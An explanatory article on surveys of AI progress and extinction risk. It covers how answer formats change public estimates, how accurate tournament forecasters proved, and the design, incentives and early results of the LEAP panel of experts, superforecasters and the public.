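The institute then gave the same members of the public a different version of the extinction questions. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), lightning killing a person during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of typing a percentage.

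| By 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, beside examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio for extinction from any cause is 750,000 (15 million divided by 20). For comparison, the choice between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions changed how long AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence to take by a factor of about two.

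This large change is easy to miss because the public's answer fell by only five percentage points, the same as the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger thinks the ratio matters more to someone who multiplies a risk by the harm it would cause. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. Percentage points matter more to someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 1%.

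The change also affects which group appears more worried. With percentages, the public's figure for extinction was five times the superforecasters'. The public's later answer was 150,000 times lower than the superforecasters' 1%. The second comparison isn't fair, since superforecasters never answered the new version, but it means we don't know which group is more worried about extinction, let alone by how much.

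### Odds, examples or both

The institute changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the estimates. Four randomly assigned groups would be enough to find out. Two would answer in percentages and two in odds, and one group in each pair would see the examples.

Asking for percentages may distort answers about very small chances. Someone who thinks extinction has almost no chance of happening may type a whole number such as 1 or 5 to mean "very unlikely". To give a chance of 1 in 15 million, the same person would have to type 0.0000067. People also tend to see percentages in election forecasts, where most numbers are fairly large, and odds in lotteries, where the chances are tiny. The 2018 survey of Americans also handled small chances poorly, because its lowest answer band included both 1 in 25 and 1 in 25 million.

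The examples could have mattered as much as the odds format. They show people how much room there is below 1% and give them specific small numbers to copy. The public's median for extinction was close to the chance of a newborn becoming president. In a later version of the survey, the institute removed the lowest examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people may be poor judges of small probabilities, or may only mean that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on the list, which suggests that the examples had some effect but doesn't show what the odds format would do without them.

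Asking the same people twice may also have contributed. If a researcher repeats a question and adds a list of tiny probabilities, respondents might take this as a hint that their original answers were too high.

Psychologists have found a related effect, in which people judge an outcome less likely after they learn the probability of each separate way it could happen. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A small subset can't explain the institute's median of 1 in 15 million, though, because at least half of the respondents must have given a chance that low or lower.

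Many people probably have an attitude to extinction risk, such as "unlikely" or "not worth worrying about", but no particular number until a survey asks for one. The odds therefore don't necessarily reveal what people really think any better than the percentages do. Karger's example of a strange percentage comes from an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. She described herself as an optimist about AI-caused extinction, then put the chance at perhaps 15%, five times the AI experts' median. That number doesn't match her optimism well, but an answer of 1 in 30 million might have matched it no better.

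### Whether experts would change their answers too

In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the tournament's results, a reader asked whether the experts' figures were also a product of the percentage format. An institute employee, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee said the format had probably affected tournament participants less, because most experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

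The reader agreed, but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous, since the public's answers had become almost a million times smaller. If the new question lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. Superforecasters would then appear slightly more worried than AI experts, reversing the original gap. The employee's reasons are plausible, but they don't rule out this reversal.

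Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted 7 out of 163 participants who put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. They could not have given this answer in the odds format, because no value of X makes "1 in X" equal to zero. They are too few to affect the medians much.

In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. It was running a large experiment on low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether that would hold up. A year later, the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

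Researchers can do this kind of research with rare events whose frequencies are known. They can't use extinction, because it usually wouldn't happen whether the risk was 5% or 1 in 15 million. Karger demonstrated the approach by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples don't always lower people's estimates. But lightning is a useful guide to bee stings because both are familiar accidents that kill a few people each year. Human extinction has no comparable record, so the method might not work for it.

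### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The questions covered nuclear and biological weapons, climate technology and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute published its analysis that September and summarized it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like being at the 3rd percentile.

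Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, where both groups had expected too little. The institute compared the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
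| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On all four, experts gave at least twice as much probability as superforecasters to what happened. This is good evidence that AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters about AI progress between 2022 and 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI experts are better forecasters of AI in general, because all four results came from the same general improvement in language models.

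Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI experts may have understood their field better, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they work on and happened to be right about AI.

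### Why simple rules beat people

Individual forecasters, including experts and superforecasters, did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules suit both. A forecaster who considers every way a rare event could occur may give it a chance of a few percent, and then loses a little accuracy each time it doesn't happen. The no-change rule avoids that loss, though it would do badly if many of the questions involved sudden changes.

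Individual errors also reduced participants' accuracy. When the institute took the median of their forecasts, which cancelled out many of these errors, accuracy improved by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and they did not beat the trend. A group's median forecast can therefore be much more accurate than most of its members' forecasts.

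### Knowledge, conditions and the choice of questions

The public's poor overall score doesn't necessarily mean that it knew less about AI, since these respondents could have scored well on AI and poorly on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the public one overall score and doesn't list which AI questions they answered.

Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about a subject and always answers 30% loses 0.09 on a rare event that doesn't happen, while a forecaster who answers 2% loses 0.0004. But on the Olympiad question, which resolved yes, an answer of 30% loses 0.49, compared with 0.84 for the experts' 8.6% and 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3%. Someone who habitually gives middling probabilities would therefore score badly on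 a set of questions made up mostly of rare events, despite doing better on the AI question.

The overall score doesn't show whether this happened in the tournament, but the 2018 survey of Americans suggests that many people give middling probabilities to almost everything. The public's overestimates of rare events might also explain part of its deficit. If so, the score partly measures how well people handle small probabilities, which people also had difficulty with in the odds experiment.

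The conditions also differed. Tournament participants had four months, access to other people's arguments and a possible bonus, and the institute scored their final forecasts. Pay can improve lay forecasts. In a separate experiment that Karger described, the institute asked 1,500 members of the public about events whose outcomes would soon be known. It paid one group for accuracy and another for predicting superforecasters' answers. Both did better than a group with no such incentive, though Karger didn't say by how much.

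The institute could not measure whether forecasts on the short-run questions improved after discussion, because too few participants gave both early and late forecasts on them. Karger considers this a flaw in the design. A better test would give some members of the public the same time, teams and bonuses as the experts, and ask some experts to answer in one sitting.

The evidence indicates that tournament participants were more accurate than the surveyed graduates across the 38 questions. The graduates' deficit of 1.82 standard deviations is ten times the difference between the tournament's best and worst groups, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The evidence doesn't show that the public would have done as badly under the same conditions, or that experts were more accurate than the public about AI.

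### Accurate forecasters disagreed about extinction

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help show whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by their scores on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores are therefore almost no help in choosing between the experts' 3% estimate for AI-caused extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

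People who disagreed about 2100 often agreed about the next few years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. If two people give the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is more accurate.

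More questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI. They may show a clearer difference in how accurately the groups forecast progress, but they will probably do less to settle the argument about risk. When the institute asked its 22 strongly divided participants how various events before 2030 would change their minds, even the most informative question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

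## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: the same questions put to all groups at once

The tournament compared people who had worked on their forecasts for four months with graduates who had filled in a survey. In June 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions in the same weeks. The institute plans to run it every month for at least three years. Differences in wording, format or date can't explain the gaps between these groups, though differences in recruitment, pay and effort still might.

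### One questionnaire for three groups

Murphy and colleagues report on the first three surveys, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public took part. The experts were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists.

Each survey has five or six questions. All three groups see the same background information, current figure (where one exists), and resolution criteria. One early question concerned FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Panelists forecast the highest score that any AI model would reach by three dates. They read that the best score so far was 19%, that the research group Epoch AI would supply the result, and that a new, harder tier of problems would not count.

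Many of the questions call for quantile forecasts. For FrontierMath, each person gave three scores, which they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below, respectively. A group's headline forecast is the median of its members' 50% answers.

Careful drafting didn't prevent every misunderstanding. The team threw out a question about AI in schools because panelists had read it in opposite ways.

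### How the gap changes with the date

These are the headline forecasts on four of the questions:

| Question | Year | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath | 2025 | 31% | 27% |
| | 2027 | 55% | 38% |
| | 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars | 2027 | 7% | 5% |
| | 2030 | 20% | 12% |
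| Share of new drugs' US sales from AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| | 2040 | 25% | 15% |

On FrontierMath, the gap between expert and public forecasts grows from 4 percentage points for 2025 to 25 points for 2030. On drugs, the public expected more than the experts did for 2027 but less for 2040, perhaps because experts know how long clinical trials take.

Murphy and colleagues tested 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected significantly less progress than experts in 71% of them and significantly more in 21%. The 68 tests are not independent, because they come from only 14 questions, and someone who gives a low figure for 2027 will usually give a low one for 2030 too. But experts and the public gave similar forecasts for AI's electricity use, and the public gave a slightly higher probability to the panel's scenario of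 rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports another exception, from the fourth survey. Panelists forecast when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion, and the public's median was 2031, a year before the experts'.

The gap between experts and the public also depends on which quantile one compares. For self-driving cars in 2030, the median expert gave 8%, 20% and 35% as the three quantiles, and the median member of the public gave 5%, 12% and 20%. The two groups differ by only 3 points on how little progress there might be, but by 15 points on how much. A survey that collected only one number from each person would not have shown this.

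Superforecasters' forecasts did not always fall between the public's and the experts'. They expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of trips in 2030, less than the public did, but expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales in 2040, far more than the experts did. In most cases, though, their forecasts did not differ significantly from the experts'.

### What "16% more likely" means

Murphy and colleagues summarize all 68 forecasts by reporting that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. The figure comes from a statistic called Cliff's delta, which is based on every possible pairing of an expert with a member of the public. For one forecast, it is the share of pairs in which the expert expects more progress minus the share in which the member of the public does.

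A delta of 0.16 means that, if there are no ties, the expert expects more progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%. If the groups had identical views, each share would be 50%. Ties lower both shares, so if the two people gave the same answer in a tenth of pairs, the same delta would mean a split of 53% to 37%.

So the expert expects faster progress in about three out of five pairs. The medians can still be far apart. On work hours, the experts' median is nearly double the public's, and the expert's forecast is higher in about 65% of pairs (delta = 0.29). The other 35% exist because experts disagree so much. A quarter of them forecast 9% or less, below the public's median of 10%, and another quarter forecast 30% or more.

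Knowing that a person is an expert therefore helps little in predicting that person's forecast, even though the groups' medians clearly differ. Knowing the expert's field helps even less. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers and found significant differences in 32 (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Each group has only about 70 to 120 people, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, the choice of experts seems to matter less here than in Walsh's comparison, where it could shrink the gap with the public from 22 years to one.

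### A public that likes forecasting

The team recruited most of its lay respondents from people who had taken part in the institute's earlier studies through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform. It invited about 2,600 who had been highly engaged in demanding projects lasting several weeks. The first round produced too few Republicans over 50 and too few people without a college degree, so the team looked for more of both.

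The team then reweighted the sample to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. For example, if people over 65 made up 10% of respondents but 20% of adults, each of them would count roughly twice. This corrects only for the listed traits. A retired Republican who enjoys weeks of forecasting exercises is given more weight to represent retired Republicans who would have quit.

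It is hard to know which way this biases the results. If people who volunteer for long online studies are keener on technology, the wider public probably expects less progress than this sample does, and the true gap between the public and experts is larger. But less engaged respondents might give middling answers to everything, as many people seem to have done in the 2018 survey of Americans, and that would raise some forecasts and lower others.

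In the first three surveys, reweighting moved no public median by more than about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most hardly moved at all. This is good evidence that imbalances in age or party don't explain the gap between public and expert forecasts. Because the reweighting didn't adjust for engagement, we can't tell from these results whether engagement explains the gap.

The experts are also a self-selected group. Of the about 4,000 people on the team's recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey. That is less than half the response rate of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though joining a monthly panel is a much bigger commitment than answering once. The panel also accepted people whom invitees recommended. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only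 8% of respondents. The team reweighted for both, and again the results hardly changed.

The reported medians include these weights, but the significance tests and Cliff's delta don't. The 16% figure therefore describes a panel in which effective altruists have twice their proper share. The weights barely changed the medians, so they would probably make little difference here. More basically, a significance test only addresses chance. A *p*-value below 0.001 for the gap in work hours makes chance a poor explanation for the difference between these respondents, but it doesn't show how the 93% of experts who didn't take part would have answered.

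### Eight dollars or 167

The groups also differ in what they earn and how long they take:

| Group | Pay per survey | Median time | Pay per hour at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $167 | 44 minutes | $227 |
| Superforecasters | $83 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8 | 29 minutes | $17 |

The timer stops when someone leaves the survey page, even to look something up, so the true times are probably longer. Pay doesn't seem to be the main influence on effort, since superforecasters earned half as much as experts and spent twice as long. The public's 29 minutes is also long for an opinion survey, given that Pew aims for 10 to 15.

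Lay respondents may have given lower forecasts because they thought less about them. Murphy and colleagues excluded 35 members of the public and two experts who had both rushed and written almost nothing to explain their answers. As a further check, they used the scores that 832 members of the public had earned in an earlier study on 24 short-term questions, such as Meta's share price on a certain day. They split these people into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, and compared the halves on the same 68 forecasts about AI.

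The more accurate half of the public did not look more like the experts, as it should have if poor forecasting explained the public's lower expectations. The more and less accurate halves were statistically indistinguishable in 50% of the forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress in 28% and more progress in 22%. On self-driving cars, the less accurate half tended to expect faster progress. The correlations between past accuracy and expected progress were all weak, ranging from −0.20 to 0.27.

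This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but everyone in the check belonged to the same engaged sample, so it can't show how people who dislike forecasting would answer. Skill at predicting share prices also doesn't imply knowledge of AI, and a good forecaster who first heard of FrontierMath in the survey might stay close to the 19% shown there. Paying a random half of the public participants at the experts' rate would test the effect of pay and effort much more directly.

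### A wrong starting figure

The question about work hours gave panelists a current level of 2%, based on an early draft of the study that will supply the answer. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6% in November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The background text that panelists read was also inconsistent, since it gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4% but described 2% as the average.

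Everyone saw the same mistake, but it may have affected experts and the public differently. If people made their forecasts by multiplying the 2% baseline, the experts' 18% was a ninefold increase and the public's 10% a fivefold one. Applied to 4.1%, the same multiples would have given about 37% and 21%, a gap of 16 points instead of 8. If people instead added points to the baseline, starting from 4.1% would have raised both forecasts by about 2 points and left the gap at 8.

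The direction of the gap holds in both cases because the groups used the figure in the same way. It is less certain if experts relied on their own knowledge while the public relied on the page. Scaling up only the public's forecast to correct for the error would raise it to about 21%, slightly above the experts' 18%. That is an extreme assumption, and the baseline error can't explain the public's lower forecasts on FrontierMath and self-driving cars. But the 8-point gap in work hours is weaker evidence than its tiny *p*-value suggests, and asking again with the right baseline would settle whether the gap is real.

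### Paying for honest forecasts

LEAP pays flat fees plus prizes for accuracy, which it awards using proper scoring rules. For questions about whether something will happen, it uses the Brier score, the same squared penalty as in the Olympiad example. The penalty is (*r* − *o*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a panelist believes an event is 30% likely. If she reports 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she reports 60% to make a point about how fast AI is moving, it rises to 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30. In general, someone who believes *b* and reports *r* has an expected penalty of *b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when the report equals the belief.

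Other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, so she would score better by pretending to be certain.

Quantile forecasts need a different scoring rule. For the 25% quantile, the rule penalizes each point of overestimation three times as much as each point of underestimation. A panelist therefore gets the best expected score by naming the value that she thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, which is her true 25% quantile.

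Murphy and colleagues cite some evidence that these incentives improve forecasts. In work from 2021, people paid under proper scoring rules were more accurate than people without such an incentive. This is probably the short-term experiment Karger described when he discussed the tournament. It doesn't show whether payment would raise or lower forecasts about AI.

A proper scoring rule also encourages honest reporting more than it encourages effort. Reporting 35% instead of 30% adds only 0.0025 to the expected penalty, so a panelist who stops at a rough guess loses very little. Prizes that go only to the top few can even discourage honesty, as Murphy and colleagues note, because an extreme forecast may give a panelist a better chance of winning.

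The incentive for accuracy is weakest on questions about distant dates, where most of the largest gaps between experts and the public occur. A panelist's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 could affect her prize within months, but she has to wait five years for the 2030 forecast and fifteen for a 2040 forecast. Panelists still do best by reporting what they believe on those questions, but few people will do an extra half hour of research for a small chance of a prize in 2041. The institute is testing ways to reward panelists sooner by comparing their answers with other panelists' forecasts, though it used none of them in the first three surveys.

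### Agreement about December, disagreement about the next decade

The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included two questions about the same measure. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a given rate of success, where length means the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

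| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups' median forecasts of the horizon at the end of 2026 differ by at most half an hour, but their medians for when it will reach eight hours differ by up to nine years. Taken together, the expert medians oddly imply that the horizon will more than double in eight months, from 1.5 hours to 3.4, and then take more than three years to grow by about the same factor again, to eight hours. The public's medians imply that the increase from the end-2026 level to eight hours will take about a decade. It is possible that no panelist holds either view, because each median comes from a separate set of answers.

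The format may contribute, since one question asks for a number of hours and the other for a year. The 1.5 hours shown on the page may also have given everyone the same starting point for a date eight months away, while for later dates people had to rely on their general view of AI. The FrontierMath gap also grew for later dates. If this second explanation is right, close agreement on near dates doesn't show that experts and the public have the same expectations, and a survey about the next year would miss most of the disagreement.

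Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both questions, the reverse of the usual order. Their views have also shifted more than those of experts or the public. In 2025 and again nine months later in 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. A change in who responded can't explain these shifts, because the comparison includes only people who answered both times. The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, while the gap between the public and experts widened slightly.

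### The first outcomes

Several LEAP questions now have a result or a partial one:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | At least 29% |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | Near parity in July 2026 |
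| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Similar | Similar | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% on FrontierMath in August 2025, exactly halfway between the experts' forecast and the public's. The question concerns the highest score by 1 January 2026, so later models could only raise the result, although the criteria allow the institute to adjust a score if a model has trained on the problems. Any increase would make the experts' forecast closer. The 29% has a margin of error of 3 points, which covers both forecasts, so this question can't separate the two groups by much.

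On 8 May, while the eighth survey was still open, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes (3.1 hours), which was already above the public's forecast for the whole year. If the record stayed there, the public's forecast would still be the closest of any group's. The experts' forecast becomes closer than the public's once the record passes 3.2 hours, and the superforecasters' becomes the closest of all at about 3.45 hours. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes a similar miss on METR's other measure, the horizon at 50% success, where one forecaster's January forecast for the year already looked too cautious by early March.

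The eight-hour question may be harder to judge. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so estimates near that length are based on few tasks.

Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in late 2025 their median forecast for the best score on the hard problems was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the post pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, so a single problem is worth almost 7 percentage points. Even so, the experts' forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, roughly three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved.

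### Level with the superforecasters

ForecastBench, which the institute also runs, compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. In the fifth LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster score on it by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

Superforecasters who expected AI to win early on ForecastBench may have been influenced partly by a low opinion of the test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes their written explanations. Several thought AI would win early because the human forecasts date from 2024, many questions reward access to data, and the institute tests new systems so often that one could pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down the milestone, but the comments come from the survey itself.

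By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI had also overtaken them on questions from prediction platforms, which depend more on judgement than questions drawn from data series do. Overall, the institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with a lead. It also warns that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

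These details hardly affect how the three groups rank on this question. If AI takes a clear lead at any time before 2029, superforecasters will have been closest, experts second and the public last.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the small print

In the second survey, panelists estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports expert medians of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. One expert with a low forecast quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from anything serious on these problems.

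On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The organizations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

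The LEAP question has its own criteria. It resolves "yes" if there are credible reports by the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's part was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". If there are no such reports, the question resolves "no".

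The criteria don't mention the prize, yet many panelists gave low forecasts on the grounds that the institute must wait at least two years after publication before paying it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, responds to Alpöge's announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) explains that a computer check isn't enough under the prize rules, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute can withhold payment for now without denying that a solution exists, so the first condition may already be met. The Forecasting Research Institute would have to decide whether calling the proof historic while withholding the prize counts as reporting that someone has found a solution.

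The test of substantial assistance is also open to dispute. By his own account, Alpöge guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion sounds both original and important, but five specialists could reasonably disagree about whether he would have found the step alone.

If the question resolves "yes" by the end of 2027, a forecast of 10% receives a Brier penalty of 0.81. If the Clay institute waits until 2028 to report a solution, the same forecast receives 0.01, although the proof and its date are unchanged. This is the hard-deadline problem again, caused here by an institution's caution instead of a week's delay. Readers would learn little from either result about which group forecasts better, because all three gave similar probabilities. Scores would differ more between individual experts. After a "yes", the most confident tenth, who gave at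 least 44% for 2027, would receive a penalty of about 0.31 or less, while the least confident quarter, who gave 3% or less, would receive at least 0.94.

Such scores may not show whose views on 2040 to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the earlier tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-run views on risk. LEAP is more likely to reveal a link, because the same people forecast the same measure for near and distant dates, but most of the distant forecasts can't be scored for years.

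## Questions that ask how a panel will vote: scenarios and AGI

No institution has the job of deciding whether AI progress has been "rapid" or whether AGI exists, the way the Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether someone has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted LEAP to cover such questions and to score the answers, so it uses its own panel's later opinions to settle them. Participants predict what LEAP's experts will say about AI at a later date, and the institute plans to ask those experts then.

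Murphy and colleagues prefer to score forecasts against published data or outside research where they exist. In the first three surveys, three questions, on the overall pace of progress, AI's cognitive limitations and the barriers to its adoption, relied on the panel's later opinion instead. Another option is to leave a vague question unscored, as the institute did when it asked people to rank AI's impact alongside that of credit cards and electricity. It offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

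The institute can score forecasts against the panel's vote, but each forecast depends both on what someone expects of AI and on how they think the panel will judge it. Only the first matters when comparing lay and expert views about AI.

### Three scenarios for 2030

The first survey described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take up to five days and draft a publishable novel. In the "rapid" scenario, it outperforms every freelance programmer, runs companies as well as very good chief executives, and does years of research in months or even days.

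Participants divided 100% among the scenarios. These are the figures for "rapid":

| Group | Average | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5% to 19% |
| Experts | 23% | 10% to 30% |
| Public | 26% | 12% to 35% |

Experts gave "slow" an average of 28%, which leaves about half for "moderate". The public gave "rapid" a higher average than the experts did, the reverse of the usual order on LEAP.

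When the institute released its report in November 2025, it presented the experts' 23% as the chance of a rapid scenario. But the question had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out the mismatch. Another writer on the same forum, titotal, worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), and found that the report had mixed up three quantities:

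- the chance that progress will be rapid, which is how the main text described the answers
- the chance that the panel as a whole will pick "rapid", which is how a footnote described them
- the share of panelists who will pick "rapid", which is what the question asked for

### One belief, several answers

In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. Her chance that the panel picks "rapid" is therefore

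0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. More than two-fifths of that comes from cases in which the panel is wrong. The panel doesn't need to lean towards "rapid" for this to happen. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong either way, her answer is still 28%, because she thinks slower progress is much more likely and there are more chances to mistake it for rapid progress.

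The question about the share of panelists is harder to answer. Suppose she expects 90% of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The share she expects on average is again 36%, but the most likely result is 20%. For a panel of 57 people, titotal gets almost the same figures, 35% and 20%. The institute penalizes squared error on questions like this, so 36% would give her the best expected score. Someone who pictures only the most likely vote would write 20%, and someone who misses the part about panelists would write 23%.

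Bouchard illustrates the problem with the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. They will all know whether it has, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might reasonably answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

Under squared-error scoring, though, their best answers would be 51% and 49%, which are the probabilities the researchers want. The design therefore works when the judges are certain to be unanimous and correct, and when respondents know they should give an average. Neither is a safe assumption for a vote on AI progress.

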